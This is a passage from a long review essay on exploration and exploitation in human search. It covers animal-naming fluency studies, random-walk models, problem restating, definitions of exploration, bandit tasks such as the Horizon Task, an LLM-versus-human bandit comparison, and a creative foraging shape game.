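Students whose last gap in a patch was closer to their overall average named more animals. Each extra second of difference went with about five fewer animals. Hills and colleagues took this as evidence that good timing helps. But part of the link may arise because students who are slow throughout have longer gaps, and so larger differences in seconds, and also name fewer animals in three minutes.

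Hills and colleagues also compared models of how people choose the next animal. One model always used two cues, similarity to the previous animal and how common the animal's name is. Another, the switching model, used only commonness at each switch. With switches defined by similarity, the switching model fitted 131 of the 141 students better. Some of that advantage is built in, because that definition places switches where similarity is low, which is where ignoring similarity helps most. When switches were defined by category instead, the switching model fitted only 85 students better.

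It is also hard to separate exploration from exploitation in this task by timing the responses. If someone types "wolf", pauses for six seconds and types "whale", the pause includes both a failed search for another animal like a wolf and the search for a new patch, as Hills and colleagues point out. The typed list doesn't show when the first search ended and the second began.

### The random-walk objection

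Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, showed that the same pattern can arise without any decision to leave a patch. They built a network of 5,018 words from an earlier study in which people responded to a cue word with the first associated words that came to mind. Each word links to the words people gave in response to it, so "bed" might link to "pillow".

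Abbott and colleagues' simulated searcher starts at "animal" and follows a randomly chosen link at each step. It names an animal the first time it lands on it, and the number of steps since the last new animal represents the pause before it. If the searcher visits dog, cat, dog and mouse in that order, it names three animals, and "mouse" takes two steps. They tried four versions, with links either equally likely or weighted by how often people had made the association, and with or without a 5% chance at each step of jumping back to "animal".

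They ran 141 searches of 2,000 steps with each version and analysed the results as Hills and colleagues had analysed the students. All four versions reproduced the main findings. The first animal in a new cluster took longer than average to find, and the second took less time. In at least 138 of the 141 searches, the gap before a switch was not significantly different from the searcher's overall average. Searchers whose gaps before a switch were further from their average found fewer animals, even though none of them had a rule for when to leave.

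The pattern arises because related animals have many links to each other in the network and few to the rest, so a random searcher tends to stay among them for a while. It finds new animals more slowly as it revisits ones it has already named, until it happens to wander out. Abbott and colleagues confirmed this with a simpler model whose only information was which animals belong to the same cluster. At each step the searcher usually moved within the cluster and occasionally left it, and this produced the same pattern.

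Jones, Hills and Todd, in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, replied that the comparison was unfair because people produce word associations by searching their memories. Someone who answers "cat" to "dog" is doing nearly the same thing as someone who types "cat" after "dog" in a list of animals. A network built from such answers may therefore already contain the search process that the model is supposed to explain. Jones and colleagues called this a "Turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. In the extreme case, a model built from the animal lists themselves would predict those lists perfectly without explaining how people produced them.

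Later researchers tested whether a random walk could still produce the main pattern without word-association data. Avery and Jones (2018) report in *Comparing models of semantic fluency* that it did when a team led by Aida Nematzadeh built the network from recordings of speech to children. Avery and Jones then ran the random walk and the switching model on the same network, derived from BEAGLE. Both produced the pattern in the pauses, though the effect was small. The switching model better predicted which animal each student would name next, scoring 357 against 421 for the random walk on a measure where lower is better. When the network recorded only whether two animals were linked, and not how strongly, the scores were almost equal, at 432 and 435.

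The better prediction supports the idea that people use different cues within a patch and between patches. It doesn't show that they compare their current rate with an average and decide to leave, because the score depends on which animal comes next, not on when it comes. Abbott and colleagues had proposed a more direct test, in which people could ask for a hint, such as the name of an animal, whenever they wanted one. If people search strategically, they should ask at the moments the theorem predicts. Abbott and colleagues also noted that people in simulated foraging tasks stay longer in richer patches, but tend to leave at times that depend on the patch itself and not on the long-term average.

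The dispute matters for anyone who wants to identify exploration from a transcript, because a person who changes the subject after a long pause may have decided to look for something new or may simply have drifted there.

Austerweil, one of the critics, later helped to test more directly whether people leave at the best time, which is a separate question from how they do it. Zemla, Gooding and Austerweil (2023), in *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood*, analysed animal lists from 527 people aged 25 to 69, each of whom did the task three times. They used 27,736 clusters to work out how many animals people had named, on average, at each moment after entering a cluster. They then combined this curve with the average switching time of 5.9 seconds to find the best time to leave, as in the berry example. The best time to leave a cluster was after 6.89 seconds, and people left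 after 6.99 seconds on average. Age made no difference to how close people came to their own optimum.

On these figures, people spent roughly half their time switching, which was about the right amount for naming as many animals as possible. But this match is an average across many people, and the curve includes only animals that people named before they switched, so it can't show how many more they would have found by staying.

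### Many answers or creative ones

In *Switching, fast and slow*, Ovando-Tellez, Vigreux and colleagues (2025) studied a task a little closer to open-ended thinking. They gave 86 French speakers words with several meanings, such as *glace*, which can mean ice cream or a mirror, and asked for as many associated words as possible in a minute. An answer counted as a switch if it related to a different meaning from the previous one. They found the usual pattern and the same link between good timing and the number of answers, though a person looking for ideas may not want the longest possible list.

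The researchers then looked at the answers that broke the pattern. They interpreted switches that came faster than the person's average gap as possible over-exploration, and answers within the same meaning that came slower than average as possible over-exploitation. The number of such answers a person gave was related to patterns of brain connectivity and statistically accounted for part of the link between those patterns and creativity test scores. Ovando-Tellez and colleagues concluded that the best policy for creativity may differ from the best policy for producing many answers.

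These are correlations, and a single fast switch isn't necessarily a mistake under the theorem, since a new meaning may come to mind quickly. But the conclusion is plausible, because every berry counts equally in the theorem, whereas one idea that shortens the clinic manager's queue is worth more than thirty that don't.

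## Where the theories fit open-ended problems and where they do not

Bandit and foraging models assume an existing set of options or patches, a measurable reward, and a clear difference between staying and leaving. People working on an open-ended problem often have none of these. For example, suppose the clinic manager has 80 minutes to prepare a proposal for a staff meeting about the queue, and spends ten minutes on each step.

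The manager starts with online booking and picks out the appointments that patients could book for themselves, then lists six ways of reminding people who forget and settles on text messages. The manager then phones a neighbouring clinic to ask how many of its patients book online, and looks through last week's appointments to see how many would have suited online booking. Nearly half are routine checks. The manager now asks a different question, how to keep routine checks out of the doctors' diaries, and thinks of giving them to the nurses. Two nurses agree they could do this. The manager drafts a new rota for them, then goes back to online booking and adds a question that directs anyone who wants a routine check to a nurse.

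### When only the final solution counts

In a standard bandit problem every choice earns a reward, so exploring means giving up whatever the best-looking option would have earned. In the manager's 80 minutes, by contrast, only the quality of the final proposal matters, and nobody waits longer because the manager spent ten minutes talking to nurses.

*Search as a simple take-the-best heuristic* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2019) separates these two cases. Its example of the second is a hungry tourist, who may look at many restaurants but will eat only one dinner. In the experiment, 50 people searched a series of on-screen grids, each 63 squares by 63, in which each square was worth a fixed number of points. In each of 30 rounds, a participant could stay put or move to a neighbouring square, and could see only the points on the current square and its neighbours.

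In one phase, the researchers paid participants for the best square they had found, so there was no reason to go back. In another, participants moved along a line of 63 squares and earned only the points on the square where they finished. The trade-off between exploring and exploiting then returned, even though earlier squares earned no points, because someone who went too far could not get back to their best find in time. With 15 rounds left, the best plan was to go up to 7 squares further and turn back if none was better.

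People tended to turn back sooner than that, and some stopped as soon as they found a good square. One participant with 15 rounds left went only 3 squares further. According to the model the researchers fitted to these choices, someone who found a new best square worth 60 points would stop at once about 31% of the time. The figure was 66% when participants searched a full grid under the same payment rule. Yahosseini and Moussaïd suggest that people settle earlier on the grid because a good square is harder to find again there.

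Even when only the final solution counts, exploration still takes time and risks losing a good find. Only the final pick counts in best-option identification too, but that problem doesn't usually include a journey back to an earlier option. The manager can return to online booking by opening a page of notes, and so has less reason to stop early than the people in the experiment. However, those people could read the exact value of every square they reached, while the manager has no score for a half-finished proposal. Once the clinic tries the proposal out on patients, ordinary regret matters again.

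### When people restate the problem

In the episode, giving routine checks to nurses became an option only when the manager changed the question.

Designers often change the problem while they are solving it. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, asked nine experienced industrial designers to think aloud for two and a half hours while designing a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Five design teachers then marked the results out of 10. In the 26th minute, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. On learning that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails, the designer was shocked, decided to change that too, and began work on a container that would suck in litter and compress it. Another designer enlarged the task from a bin to a whole system, including how the litter leaves the train, and later cut it down again, partly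 for lack of time. The first design got the highest mark for creativity (7.6) and the second got the highest overall mark (7.0).

Dorst and Cross describe the process as co-evolution, using a model by Mary Lou Maher and colleagues. A designer notices some structure in the problem, uses it to form a first idea for a solution, develops the idea, and then sees the problem differently because of it. This continues until the problem and the solution fit each other. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found that these episodes also occurred regularly in team design, and that the team leader often initiated them.

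The study of nine designers is weak evidence that restating a problem improves the result. All nine interpreted the assignment in their own way, including those with the lowest marks, and Dorst and Cross didn't measure whether more restating went with better designs. A view of the problem that is new to the designer also may not be original. The background information included the fact that newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, and all nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately. They all considered the idea original, although 21 students had already come up with it in an earlier study.

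Restating the problem creates two difficulties for the theories. First, it changes the value of existing options without anyone trying them. Once the manager wants to keep routine checks away from doctors, a system that only fills the doctors' diaries faster becomes less valuable. Second, exploitation produced a new option in this case. The manager came up with the new question while reading last week's appointments to plan online booking, and might have missed it by dropping online booking sooner to explore more.

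The theories can still be useful between restatements of the problem. As Simon said of the architect, people work on one manageable piece until something changes the problem, and meanwhile the aim and the options may stay fairly steady. The manager can ask whether another ten minutes on reminders would be worth more than ten minutes on something else. One could also treat "look for a better question" as an option, like an unopened box in the Pandora's box problem, but calculating when to open a box requires a probability for each thing it might contain, and the manager can't list questions nobody has asked yet.

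### Two definitions, two exploration shares

In *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*, Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on people and animals and found that researchers define exploration and exploitation in three ways. Some go by behaviour and call switching between options exploration and staying with one exploitation. Others go by what the chooser expects and define exploration as taking an option that seems worse or less certain. A third group goes by outcome and counts a choice as exploration if it brings information and as exploitation if it brings a reward.

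Researchers using these definitions can reach opposite conclusions about the same data. In one popular experiment, people sample two options as often as they like and then make a single choice that counts. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig call the sampling phase pure exploration, because it yields only information. Cleotilde Gonzalez and Varun Dutt infer a gradual move from exploration to exploitation during sampling, because people switch between the options less and less.

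How much of the clinic manager's 80 minutes counts as exploration can depend heavily on the definition. Under a behavioural definition, a step is exploration if it switches to a different approach from the step before. Under an outcome definition, a step is exploration if it yields only information or an idea to look into, and exploitation if it completes part of the proposal.

| Ten-minute step | By behaviour | By outcome |
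|---|---|---|
| Picks out appointments for online booking | Exploitation | Exploitation |
| Chooses text-message reminders | Exploitation | Exploitation |
| Phones the neighbouring clinic | Exploitation | Exploration |
| Reads through last week's appointments | Exploitation | Exploration |
| Asks a new question and thinks of the nurses | Exploration | Exploration |
| Talks to two nurses | Exploitation | Exploration |
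| Drafts the nurses' rota | Exploitation | Exploitation |
| Adds a question to online booking | Exploration | Exploitation |
| **Exploration share** | **25%** | **50%** |

The exploration share doubles, and the definitions classify half the steps differently. The behavioural definition does not count the phone call as exploration, though it was an attempt to find something out, but does count the return to online booking, an approach the manager already knew well. The outcome definition handles those two steps better, but the observer has to judge what counts as part of the proposal. To use a definition based on expectations, the observer would have to ask the manager before each step how promising and how uncertain each approach seemed.

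An experimenter can avoid some of this trouble by separating information from reward. Mehlhorn and colleagues describe a task in which people either watch which of two lights comes on, for no pay, which is clearly exploration, or bet on one without seeing the result, which is clearly exploitation. Outside the laboratory, most actions bring some information and some reward, and Mehlhorn and colleagues conclude that exploration and exploitation are best seen as points on a continuum. They add that the distinction may often be a framework researchers apply to behaviour rather than a choice the person is making.

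Observers can still apply the labels consistently if they define them beforehand, and they can check whether a conclusion holds under a second definition. If people with a higher exploration share produce better proposals under both definitions, the finding deserves more confidence than if it appears under only one.

### The level of description

A new pricing scheme within an existing business plan, like the comparison of software suppliers, is exploration at one level and exploitation at another. The manager's exploration share also depends on the level. The 25% in the table comes from treating online booking and the nurses as the two approaches. If each task counts as a separate approach, every step after the first is a switch, and the behavioural exploration share is 88%. If everything the manager did counts as one approach (rearranging the work of existing staff, as opposed to hiring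 another doctor), the share is 0%.

Two people's shares are therefore comparable only if the observer used the same level for both. The right amount of exploration can also differ between levels. Mehlhorn and colleagues cite work by Edward Vul and others showing that someone who gathers too little information to get a single decision right may still do best over many decisions, because deciding quickly leaves time for more of them. A manager who picks the first decent reminder system may explore too little among reminder systems but about the right amount overall.

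### One scale or two quantities

Dividing effort into percentages of exploration and exploitation puts the two at opposite ends of one scale, so more of one means less of the other. Gupta, Smith and Shalley (2006), in *The interplay between exploration and exploitation*, asked whether this is right or the two are orthogonal, meaning the amount of one doesn't determine the amount of the other. Chanda and McKelvey (2020), in *Back to the basics*, used March's simulation to argue that both views are acceptable under different assumptions.

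If each minute counts as either exploration or exploitation, a single scale between the two suits one person with 80 minutes, because ten more minutes of exploration leave ten fewer for exploitation. It fits a clinic with ten staff less well, since the nurses can try a new way of working while the receptionists improve the old one. Lavie, Kang and Rosenkopf (2011) recommend a similar division for firms, which they think can avoid some of the trade-offs by exploring in one domain while exploiting in another.

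Even for one person, the percentage of work spent exploring doesn't show how much work they did. A manager who spends 40 minutes exploring and 40 exploiting has the same percentage as one who spends five minutes on each. *Unpacking Organizational Ambidexterity* (Cao, Gedajlovic and Zhang, 2009) addresses this in firms by separating the balance between the two activities from their combined amount. An observer can do the same with a transcript by reporting the minutes or number of steps alongside the percentage.

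### Divergent and convergent thinking

Exploration and exploitation differ from divergent and convergent thinking, though the two pairs are easy to confuse. The psychologist J. P. Guilford introduced the latter terms in the 1950s. Divergent thinking produces many different answers, as when someone lists uses for a brick, and convergent thinking narrows the possibilities to one. Guilford's terms describe whether the number of candidate answers is growing or shrinking, while exploration and exploitation depend on whether the value of those candidates is already known.

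The two distinctions often coincide, but not always. Thinking up entirely new ways to shorten a queue is both divergent and exploratory. When the manager listed six ways of reminding patients, the thinking was divergent, but all six supported online booking, so the step was exploitation at the level of approaches. Asking two nurses whether they could take on routine checks was exploration under the outcome definition, but it produced no new ideas and brought the manager closer to a decision. In a bandit problem, a person can explore without any divergent thinking by choosing the less familiar of two options.

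A test that counts how many uses someone can think of for a brick doesn't measure how much of their search is exploration. Someone who answers with a wall, a shed and a garage has given three answers from one patch, things to build.

### Whether a belief can be exploratory

So far, exploring has meant doing something, such as phoning a clinic or moving to another square. Aronowitz (2021), in *Exploring by Believing*, argues that people can also explore through what they believe. Sometimes one belief looks more accurate on current evidence, while another would lead to more learning and so to greater accuracy in the long run. Aronowitz argues that the features that create the trade-off for actions apply equally to belief, and concludes that it is sometimes rationally permissible to choose the belief that leads to more learning.

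Such a belief has a cost. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that online booking will shorten the queue. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the manager's confidence matches the evidence, the expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and any other level of confidence has a worse one. At 50% it is 0.25. Moving to 50% without new evidence could pay off only if the extra doubt led the manager to learn something that improved later beliefs by more than that. Many philosophers think that nobody should make such a move. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Ru Ye tries to resist one of their main arguments, which is that a person with coherent probabilities always expects those probabilities to be more accurate than any others.

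The obvious objection is that the manager can remain 70% confident and still talk to the nurses. The manager would then explore by acting, and the belief could follow the evidence. The announcement of Aronowitz's talk at Washington University in St. Louis suggests a possible reply, which is that the result depends on the connection between what people believe and how they imagine. A manager who is fairly sure about online booking may never picture the nurses' working day in enough detail to know what to ask them.

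Other philosophers try to get the same benefit without changing the belief. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* proposes that a researcher can endorse a theory, committing to it for inquiry without believing it. His *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons* gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued a bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers that most of their field had abandoned in the 1950s, and later shared a Nobel Prize. The reasons for pursuing an idea need not be evidence that it is true. The idea may just be easy to test, like the manager's idea about the nurses, which took one conversation to check.

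In *Rational Hypothesis*, Palmira defends an attitude between belief and pretence, in which a person leans towards an answer and lets it guide further work while treating the question as open. Palmira cites studies in which groups with real disagreements did better than groups where someone played devil's advocate. These results suggest that some real commitment to an unproven idea is useful. But a leaning may be enough, so the studies don't establish that people need exploratory beliefs.

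For open-ended problems, endorsement or a leaning seems enough in most cases, because people can develop a proposal while openly doubting it. The manager can draft the nurses' rota without being convinced it will work. Aronowitz's argument matters most where doubt would stop someone from imagining an alternative at all. Such cases are unlikely to be visible in a transcript, because it doesn't record ideas that never came to mind.

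## Experiments on choosing among options with unknown rewards

Laboratory choice tasks avoid many of these difficulties. All the options are on the screen, every choice earns points, and the experimenter can control how much a participant knows about each option. Such tasks can't show how people come up with new options, but they can show when people seek information and when they just choose less predictably.

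### The Horizon Task

In an ordinary bandit task, it is hard to tell why someone chose an option. People soon start choosing the better-looking option more often, so the option they know less about usually also looks worse. Someone who chooses it may want information or may be careless. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task, reported in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014), to separate these explanations.

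Each game has two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. A machine's payouts vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8, and the two averages differ by between 4 and 30 points. The computer dictates the first four choices. In some games participants must play one machine once and the other three times, and in others they must play each machine twice. After that, they choose freely, once in short games and six times in long ones. They know each game's length from the start, and their results stay on the screen.

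The researchers analysed only the first free choice, because at that point the participant's own preferences have not yet affected how much they know about each machine. In a short game, nobody can use what they learn from that choice. In a long game, there are five more choices in which to use it. This gives two measures:

- **Directed exploration.** After unequal forced choices, how much more often do people choose the machine they have seen only once when they have six choices left instead of one?
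- **Random exploration.** After equal forced choices, how much more often do they choose the machine with the lower average when they have six choices left instead of one?

Subtracting the short-game figure removes a person's general liking for uncertainty from the first measure, and their ordinary carelessness from the second.

Wilson and colleagues also fitted a model to the choices. Leaving out any preference for the left or right machine, the probability of choosing the less familiar machine is

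p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + A)/σ))

where d is how many points its average so far is above the other machine's, A is a bonus for information, and σ is the amount of noise in the decision. Suppose the less familiar machine is 6 points behind. With no bonus and σ = 5, a person chooses it 23% of the time. Doubling the noise raises this to 35%, while adding a bonus of 8 points raises it to 60%. Noise alone can only bring the probability closer to 50%, but a bonus can take it past 50%.

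In the long games, students were equally likely to choose either machine when the less familiar one was 8 points behind. This bonus for the less familiar machine was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of the 30 students in the analysis, and choices were more random for 28. The best possible player would have used a somewhat smaller bonus and no randomness. But the best choices are usually too hard to compute, and according to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026), a well-judged amount of randomness can come close to optimal performance.

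A later study found weaker evidence of directed exploration. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave the task to 82 students. The students chose the machine with the lower average 29% of the time in short games and 36% in long ones. They chose the less familiar machine 51% of the time in short games and 55% in long ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

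The students also answered questions such as whether they would prefer a small sum today or a larger one in two weeks. Those less willing to wait showed less directed exploration, as theory predicts, since the benefits of information come later. Unexpectedly, the link seemed to come from the short games, where impatient students chose the less familiar machine more often. A low score for directed exploration can therefore reflect a preference for uncertain options when there is nothing to gain from learning about them.

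### When the rewards drift

In the Horizon Task, each machine's average payoff stays fixed throughout a game. In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) instead had fourteen people in a brain scanner choose repeatedly among four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted at random.

The researchers used a learning model to estimate what each person expected from each machine. They counted a choice as exploitation if it went to the machine with the highest estimate, and as exploration otherwise. By this definition, 1,515 choices (36%) were exploratory and 2,646 were exploitative. The labels depend on the accuracy of the estimates, so someone who misremembers a payoff and picks what they believe is the best machine may count as exploring.

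Daw and colleagues found no sign of an uncertainty bonus in the choices, even though eleven of the fourteen participants described something like directed exploration. They said afterwards that they had sometimes tried different machines to work out which paid best. The best-fitting rule was softmax, which takes no account of uncertainty. Under this rule, the probability of choosing a machine with expected payoff Q is proportional to e^(βQ). When β is 0, the person chooses entirely at random, and the larger β is, the more they stick to the best-looking machine.

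The right frontopolar cortex, an area at the very front of the brain, was more active during exploratory choices. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, researchers magnetically stimulated this area and tested people on the Horizon Task. Stimulation reduced directed exploration but not random exploration, which is evidence that the two depend on at least partly different processes.

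### Many related options

A person can try four machines one by one, but someone with a hundred options and time for only a few has to guess about most of them. Charley Wu and colleagues studied this situation in *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* (2018), using tasks with up to 121 options. Nearby options tended to have similar rewards, so the reward from one option was a clue to the rewards of its neighbours.

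The model that best predicted people's choices used a Gaussian process, a statistical method, to estimate the rewards of untried options from the results so far. The estimates were more uncertain for options further from those already tried. A version of UCB then added a bonus for that uncertainty to each option's estimated reward.

For example, suppose rewards average 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, and someone finds a square that always gives 80. If the reward of a neighbouring square has a correlation of 0.8 with this one, the best estimate for it is 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74, and the remaining standard deviation is 20 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 12. For a distant square with a correlation of 0.1, the estimate is 53 and the standard deviation 19.9. If the person adds a bonus of one standard deviation to each estimate, the neighbour scores 86, the known square 80 and the distant square 73, so the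 person chooses the neighbour. With a bonus of three standard deviations, the person chooses the distant square, which scores 113 to the neighbour's 110.

Choosing a square next to one already tried is hard to classify as exploration or exploitation, because the square is untried but its value is partly known. Similarly, once two nurses have agreed to take on routine checks, the clinic manager faces less uncertainty in asking a third nurse than in asking a local pharmacist.

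### People and language models on the same tasks

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on two bandit tasks, using human data from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 45 people played 20 games of ten choices between two machines with fixed average rewards. In the other, 31 people made 300 choices among four machines whose average rewards drifted over time.

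The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, along with three models built to reason before answering: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Newer, more capable models have since replaced all six, so the results may not hold for current ones. Before each choice, each model received a written summary of its past choices and rewards.

With two machines, people chose the one with the better record 89% of the time, and the language models did so 84% to 96% of the time. Regret was also similar, differing by about the amount lost in one wrong choice. Although people and models both explored in around 10% of their choices, they did so in different ways. When the three basic models answered without reasoning first, their choices were more random than people's and showed less directed exploration. Reasoning generally increased directed exploration and reduced random exploration.

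When the rewards of four machines drifted over time, people had the lowest regret. They exploited at a fairly steady rate, while the language models' rates fluctuated and typically peaked around the 50th choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models committed too early, as if the rewards were fixed, and adjusted only after plenty of evidence of change. UCB had a similar early peak. Reasoning brought the models' regret much closer to the human level, especially for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, but the models still showed almost no directed exploration on this task.

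The researchers also estimated how quickly each language model's random exploration faded as the model gained experience. Random exploration hardly faded in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they kept exploring too much. It faded too fast in o3-mini, which settled early on whichever option was ahead.

### Whether the tasks measure a general tendency

If exploration is a general trait, people who explore a lot in one task should also explore a lot in others. Bettina von Helversen and colleagues tested this in *Foraging, exploration, or search?* (2018). Their 261 participants did two versions of each of three tasks: searching for fish in several ponds, playing a bandit task, and choosing a candidate from a series of applicants. People were consistent across the two versions of a task, but the researchers found no single factor behind exploration in all three tasks. The tasks differ a great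 deal, though. Someone may leave a pond because the fish are running out, but reject an applicant in the hope of finding a better one.

Results from three bandit tasks should agree more closely. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) had people complete the Horizon Task, a two-machine task and a task with four machines whose rewards drift, then repeat all three six weeks later. The final sample was 175 people. The table shows how well they kept their relative positions, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

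| Measure | Horizon Task | Two machines | Four drifting machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Influence of expected reward on choice | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Share of choices that switched option (range over the three tasks) | 0.56–0.69 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.56–0.69 |

Counting switches was more reliable than either measure from the models. The counts also agreed better across tasks, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.49. For directed exploration, the correlation was 0.39 between the two-machine and drifting tasks, but only 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon Task and the other two.

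Unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even when they measure the same thing. The highest correlation to expect is roughly the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the two-machine and drifting tasks, this limit is about 0.51, so their correlation of 0.39 may reflect quite a strong underlying link. Between the Horizon Task and either of the others, the limit is about 0.39, more than twice the observed correlations, so low reliability probably explains only part of why they were so weak.

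The Horizon Task has particular problems. Its scores are differences between two conditions, so they combine the errors of both. Witte and colleagues also gave each participant only 80 games, far fewer than in the original experiment, and did not display past results, so participants had to rely more on memory. In principle, information is more useful when the horizon is longer, but it was almost useless in these games. In Witte and colleagues' games, trying the less familiar machine at the first free choice never changed which machine looked better. In a set of games from an earlier study, it gave people a more accurate idea of which machine was better in only 9.3% of the relevant rounds.

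Whether people seem to favour or avoid uncertain options can depend on the analysis. With four slot machines whose payouts drifted, Daw and colleagues found no uncertainty bonus, and Witte and colleagues found that people avoided uncertain machines. Zhang and colleagues estimated that people favoured them, as if each point of standard deviation were worth about 0.9 points of expected reward. Their model also included a habit of repeating the last choice, worth more than 5 points. This may explain part of the disagreement, because the machine someone has just played is often the one they know best, so if a model leaves out this habit, repetition can look like a dislike of uncertainty.

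Witte and colleagues found one stable trait by combining the three tasks. People's scores on it correlated at 0.78 between the two sessions. They call it value-guided exploration, but people who score high on it follow expected rewards more closely, so it is nearer to exploitation as March defined it. People with higher scores also tended to have better working memory (a correlation of 0.37). Neither this trait nor directed exploration was significantly related to how exploratory or open people said they were in questionnaires.

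Other researchers disagree about whether there is a general tendency. Witte and colleagues report that Anvari and colleagues found no shared tendency across a broader mix of tasks, while Jach and colleagues found one across nine tasks. Directed and value-guided exploration were opposite ends of a single scale in Jach's results, whereas in Witte's, people higher on one tended to be higher on the other.

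### Choice tasks and divergent thinking

*Exploring the effects of risk-taking, exploitation, and exploration on divergent thinking* (Harada, 2023) tested whether behaviour in a bandit task predicts how well people think of alternatives. The study had 78 students working alone, 85 pairs and 61 groups of three. Each person or group made 100 choices between two boxes. One box won 10 points 70% of the time and lost 10 otherwise, and the other had the opposite odds. The boxes swapped odds after the 30th and 70th choices. Participants also had eight minutes to list unusual uses for shoes, buttons and keys. Two raters scored the lists for the number, variety, originality and detail of the ideas.

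Harada measured exploration with β from the softmax rule, where a lower β means more random choice and therefore more exploration. After adjusting for attitudes to risk and several other features of the choices, Harada found that individuals who exploited more had higher divergent-thinking scores. Groups of three scored higher when they explored more, and pairs showed no clear link between exploration and their scores.

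These results are too weak to rely on. Without the adjustments, the correlation between β and divergent thinking was 0.09 for individuals, −0.13 for pairs and −0.11 for groups of three. The analysis also used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the scores is about equal to their mean. For individuals the mean was 54 and the variance about 430, so the margins of error are probably almost three times too small. With more realistic margins, neither the link for individuals nor the one for groups of three would be statistically significant. And since β reflects only random exploration, people who seek information may still have more ideas.

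### What carries over to open-ended problems

The exploration share in these experiments varies with the task and the definition.

| Situation | What counts as exploration | Exploration share |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Task, one choice left | Choosing the machine with the lower average | 29% |
| Horizon Task, six choices left | Choosing the machine with the lower average | 36% |
| Two machines with fixed averages, ten choices | Choosing a machine without the best record | 11% |
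| Four drifting machines | Choosing a machine without the highest estimated payoff | 36% |

With one choice left, a person can't use any new information, so the 29% must come from something else, such as guesses, slips or inattention. Some of the exploration in the other rows is probably accidental too.

The result most likely to carry over to open-ended problems is that people explore more when they have more time to use what they find. The clinic manager will probably look more widely for ideas with six months to fix the queue than with one afternoon. An exploration share from a single afternoon is therefore a poor guide to how much the manager tends to explore in general, especially since even repeated bandit tasks measure individual differences imprecisely.

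The percentages don't apply to other problems, because they depend on how far apart the rewards are, how noisy they are and how fast they change. The experiments also don't show how people find options that aren't on the screen. In the Horizon Task, people can explore just by pressing the button for the less familiar machine, even carelessly. The manager couldn't choose to give routine checks to the nurses, even by accident, before thinking of it. None of these experiments measured how well people ask new questions, so they don't show whether people who readily try an uncertain machine are also good at that.

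## Experiments on searching large spaces of solutions

In the bandit tasks, every option was on the screen from the start. In other experiments, people make their own options by combining parts, such as squares or symbols. There are too many combinations to try them all, so people have to work out which ones look promising. But the experimenter has a complete list of the combinations, and a computer records every step.

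### The creative foraging game

A test that asks for unusual uses of a brick records people's answers but not how they got from one to the next. To record those steps, Hart, Mayo and colleagues designed a game with ten squares, described in *Creative foraging* (2017). The squares start in a row, and the player moves one at a time, keeping them all joined along their edges. This allows 36,446 different shapes. The researchers asked players to look for shapes they found "interesting and beautiful" and save them to a gallery. In 15 minutes, the 100 students each made an average of 306 moves and saved an average of 46 shapes.

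The researchers identified exploration and exploitation from the time between saved shapes. They labelled a phase exploration when the gaps were getting longer and exploitation when the gaps were getting shorter. They then joined neighbouring exploitation phases that a single long gap had split. The table shows the median phase of each kind and the exploration share these medians imply.

| Unit | Exploration phase | Exploitation phase | Exploration share |
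|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 53 | 50 | 51% |
| Moves | 16 | 17 | 48% |
| Saved shapes | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |

A series of random gaps would also contain runs that lengthen and runs that shorten, so timing alone doesn't show that players had two ways of working. Hart and colleagues therefore showed 67 other people sets of four shapes, three from one exploitation phase and one from another. They picked the odd one out about twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that players were collecting similar shapes within each phase. Different players also kept finding the same kinds of shapes, including digits, letters and airplanes. Shapes of different kinds lie close together in the game, so the resemblance within a phase isn't just a result of making few moves between saves.

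Players took more direct routes while exploiting. During exploration, they made about three times as many moves as necessary between two saved shapes, but during exploitation they made only about a third more than necessary. Part of this difference follows from how the phases are defined. Each move took about three seconds in both phases, so short gaps between saves mean few moves, and few moves usually mean a direct route.

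Hart and colleagues also found that players left a category long before using it up. On average, a player collected about five shapes from a category, only 6.8% of those that all players together had found in it. The researchers see this as a departure from simple foraging theory, but the animal in the berry example also leaves half the berries behind, because its rate of gain has already fallen to the average.

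It is better to compare the next shape with the average one. When players left, another shape of the same kind was only 1.3 moves away on average, while over the whole game they made 6.7 moves for every shape they saved. Someone trying to save as many shapes as possible should therefore have stayed. But the players had no such goal, and those who wanted variety may have found a fifth airplane less interesting than the first, even with plenty of shapes left in the patch.

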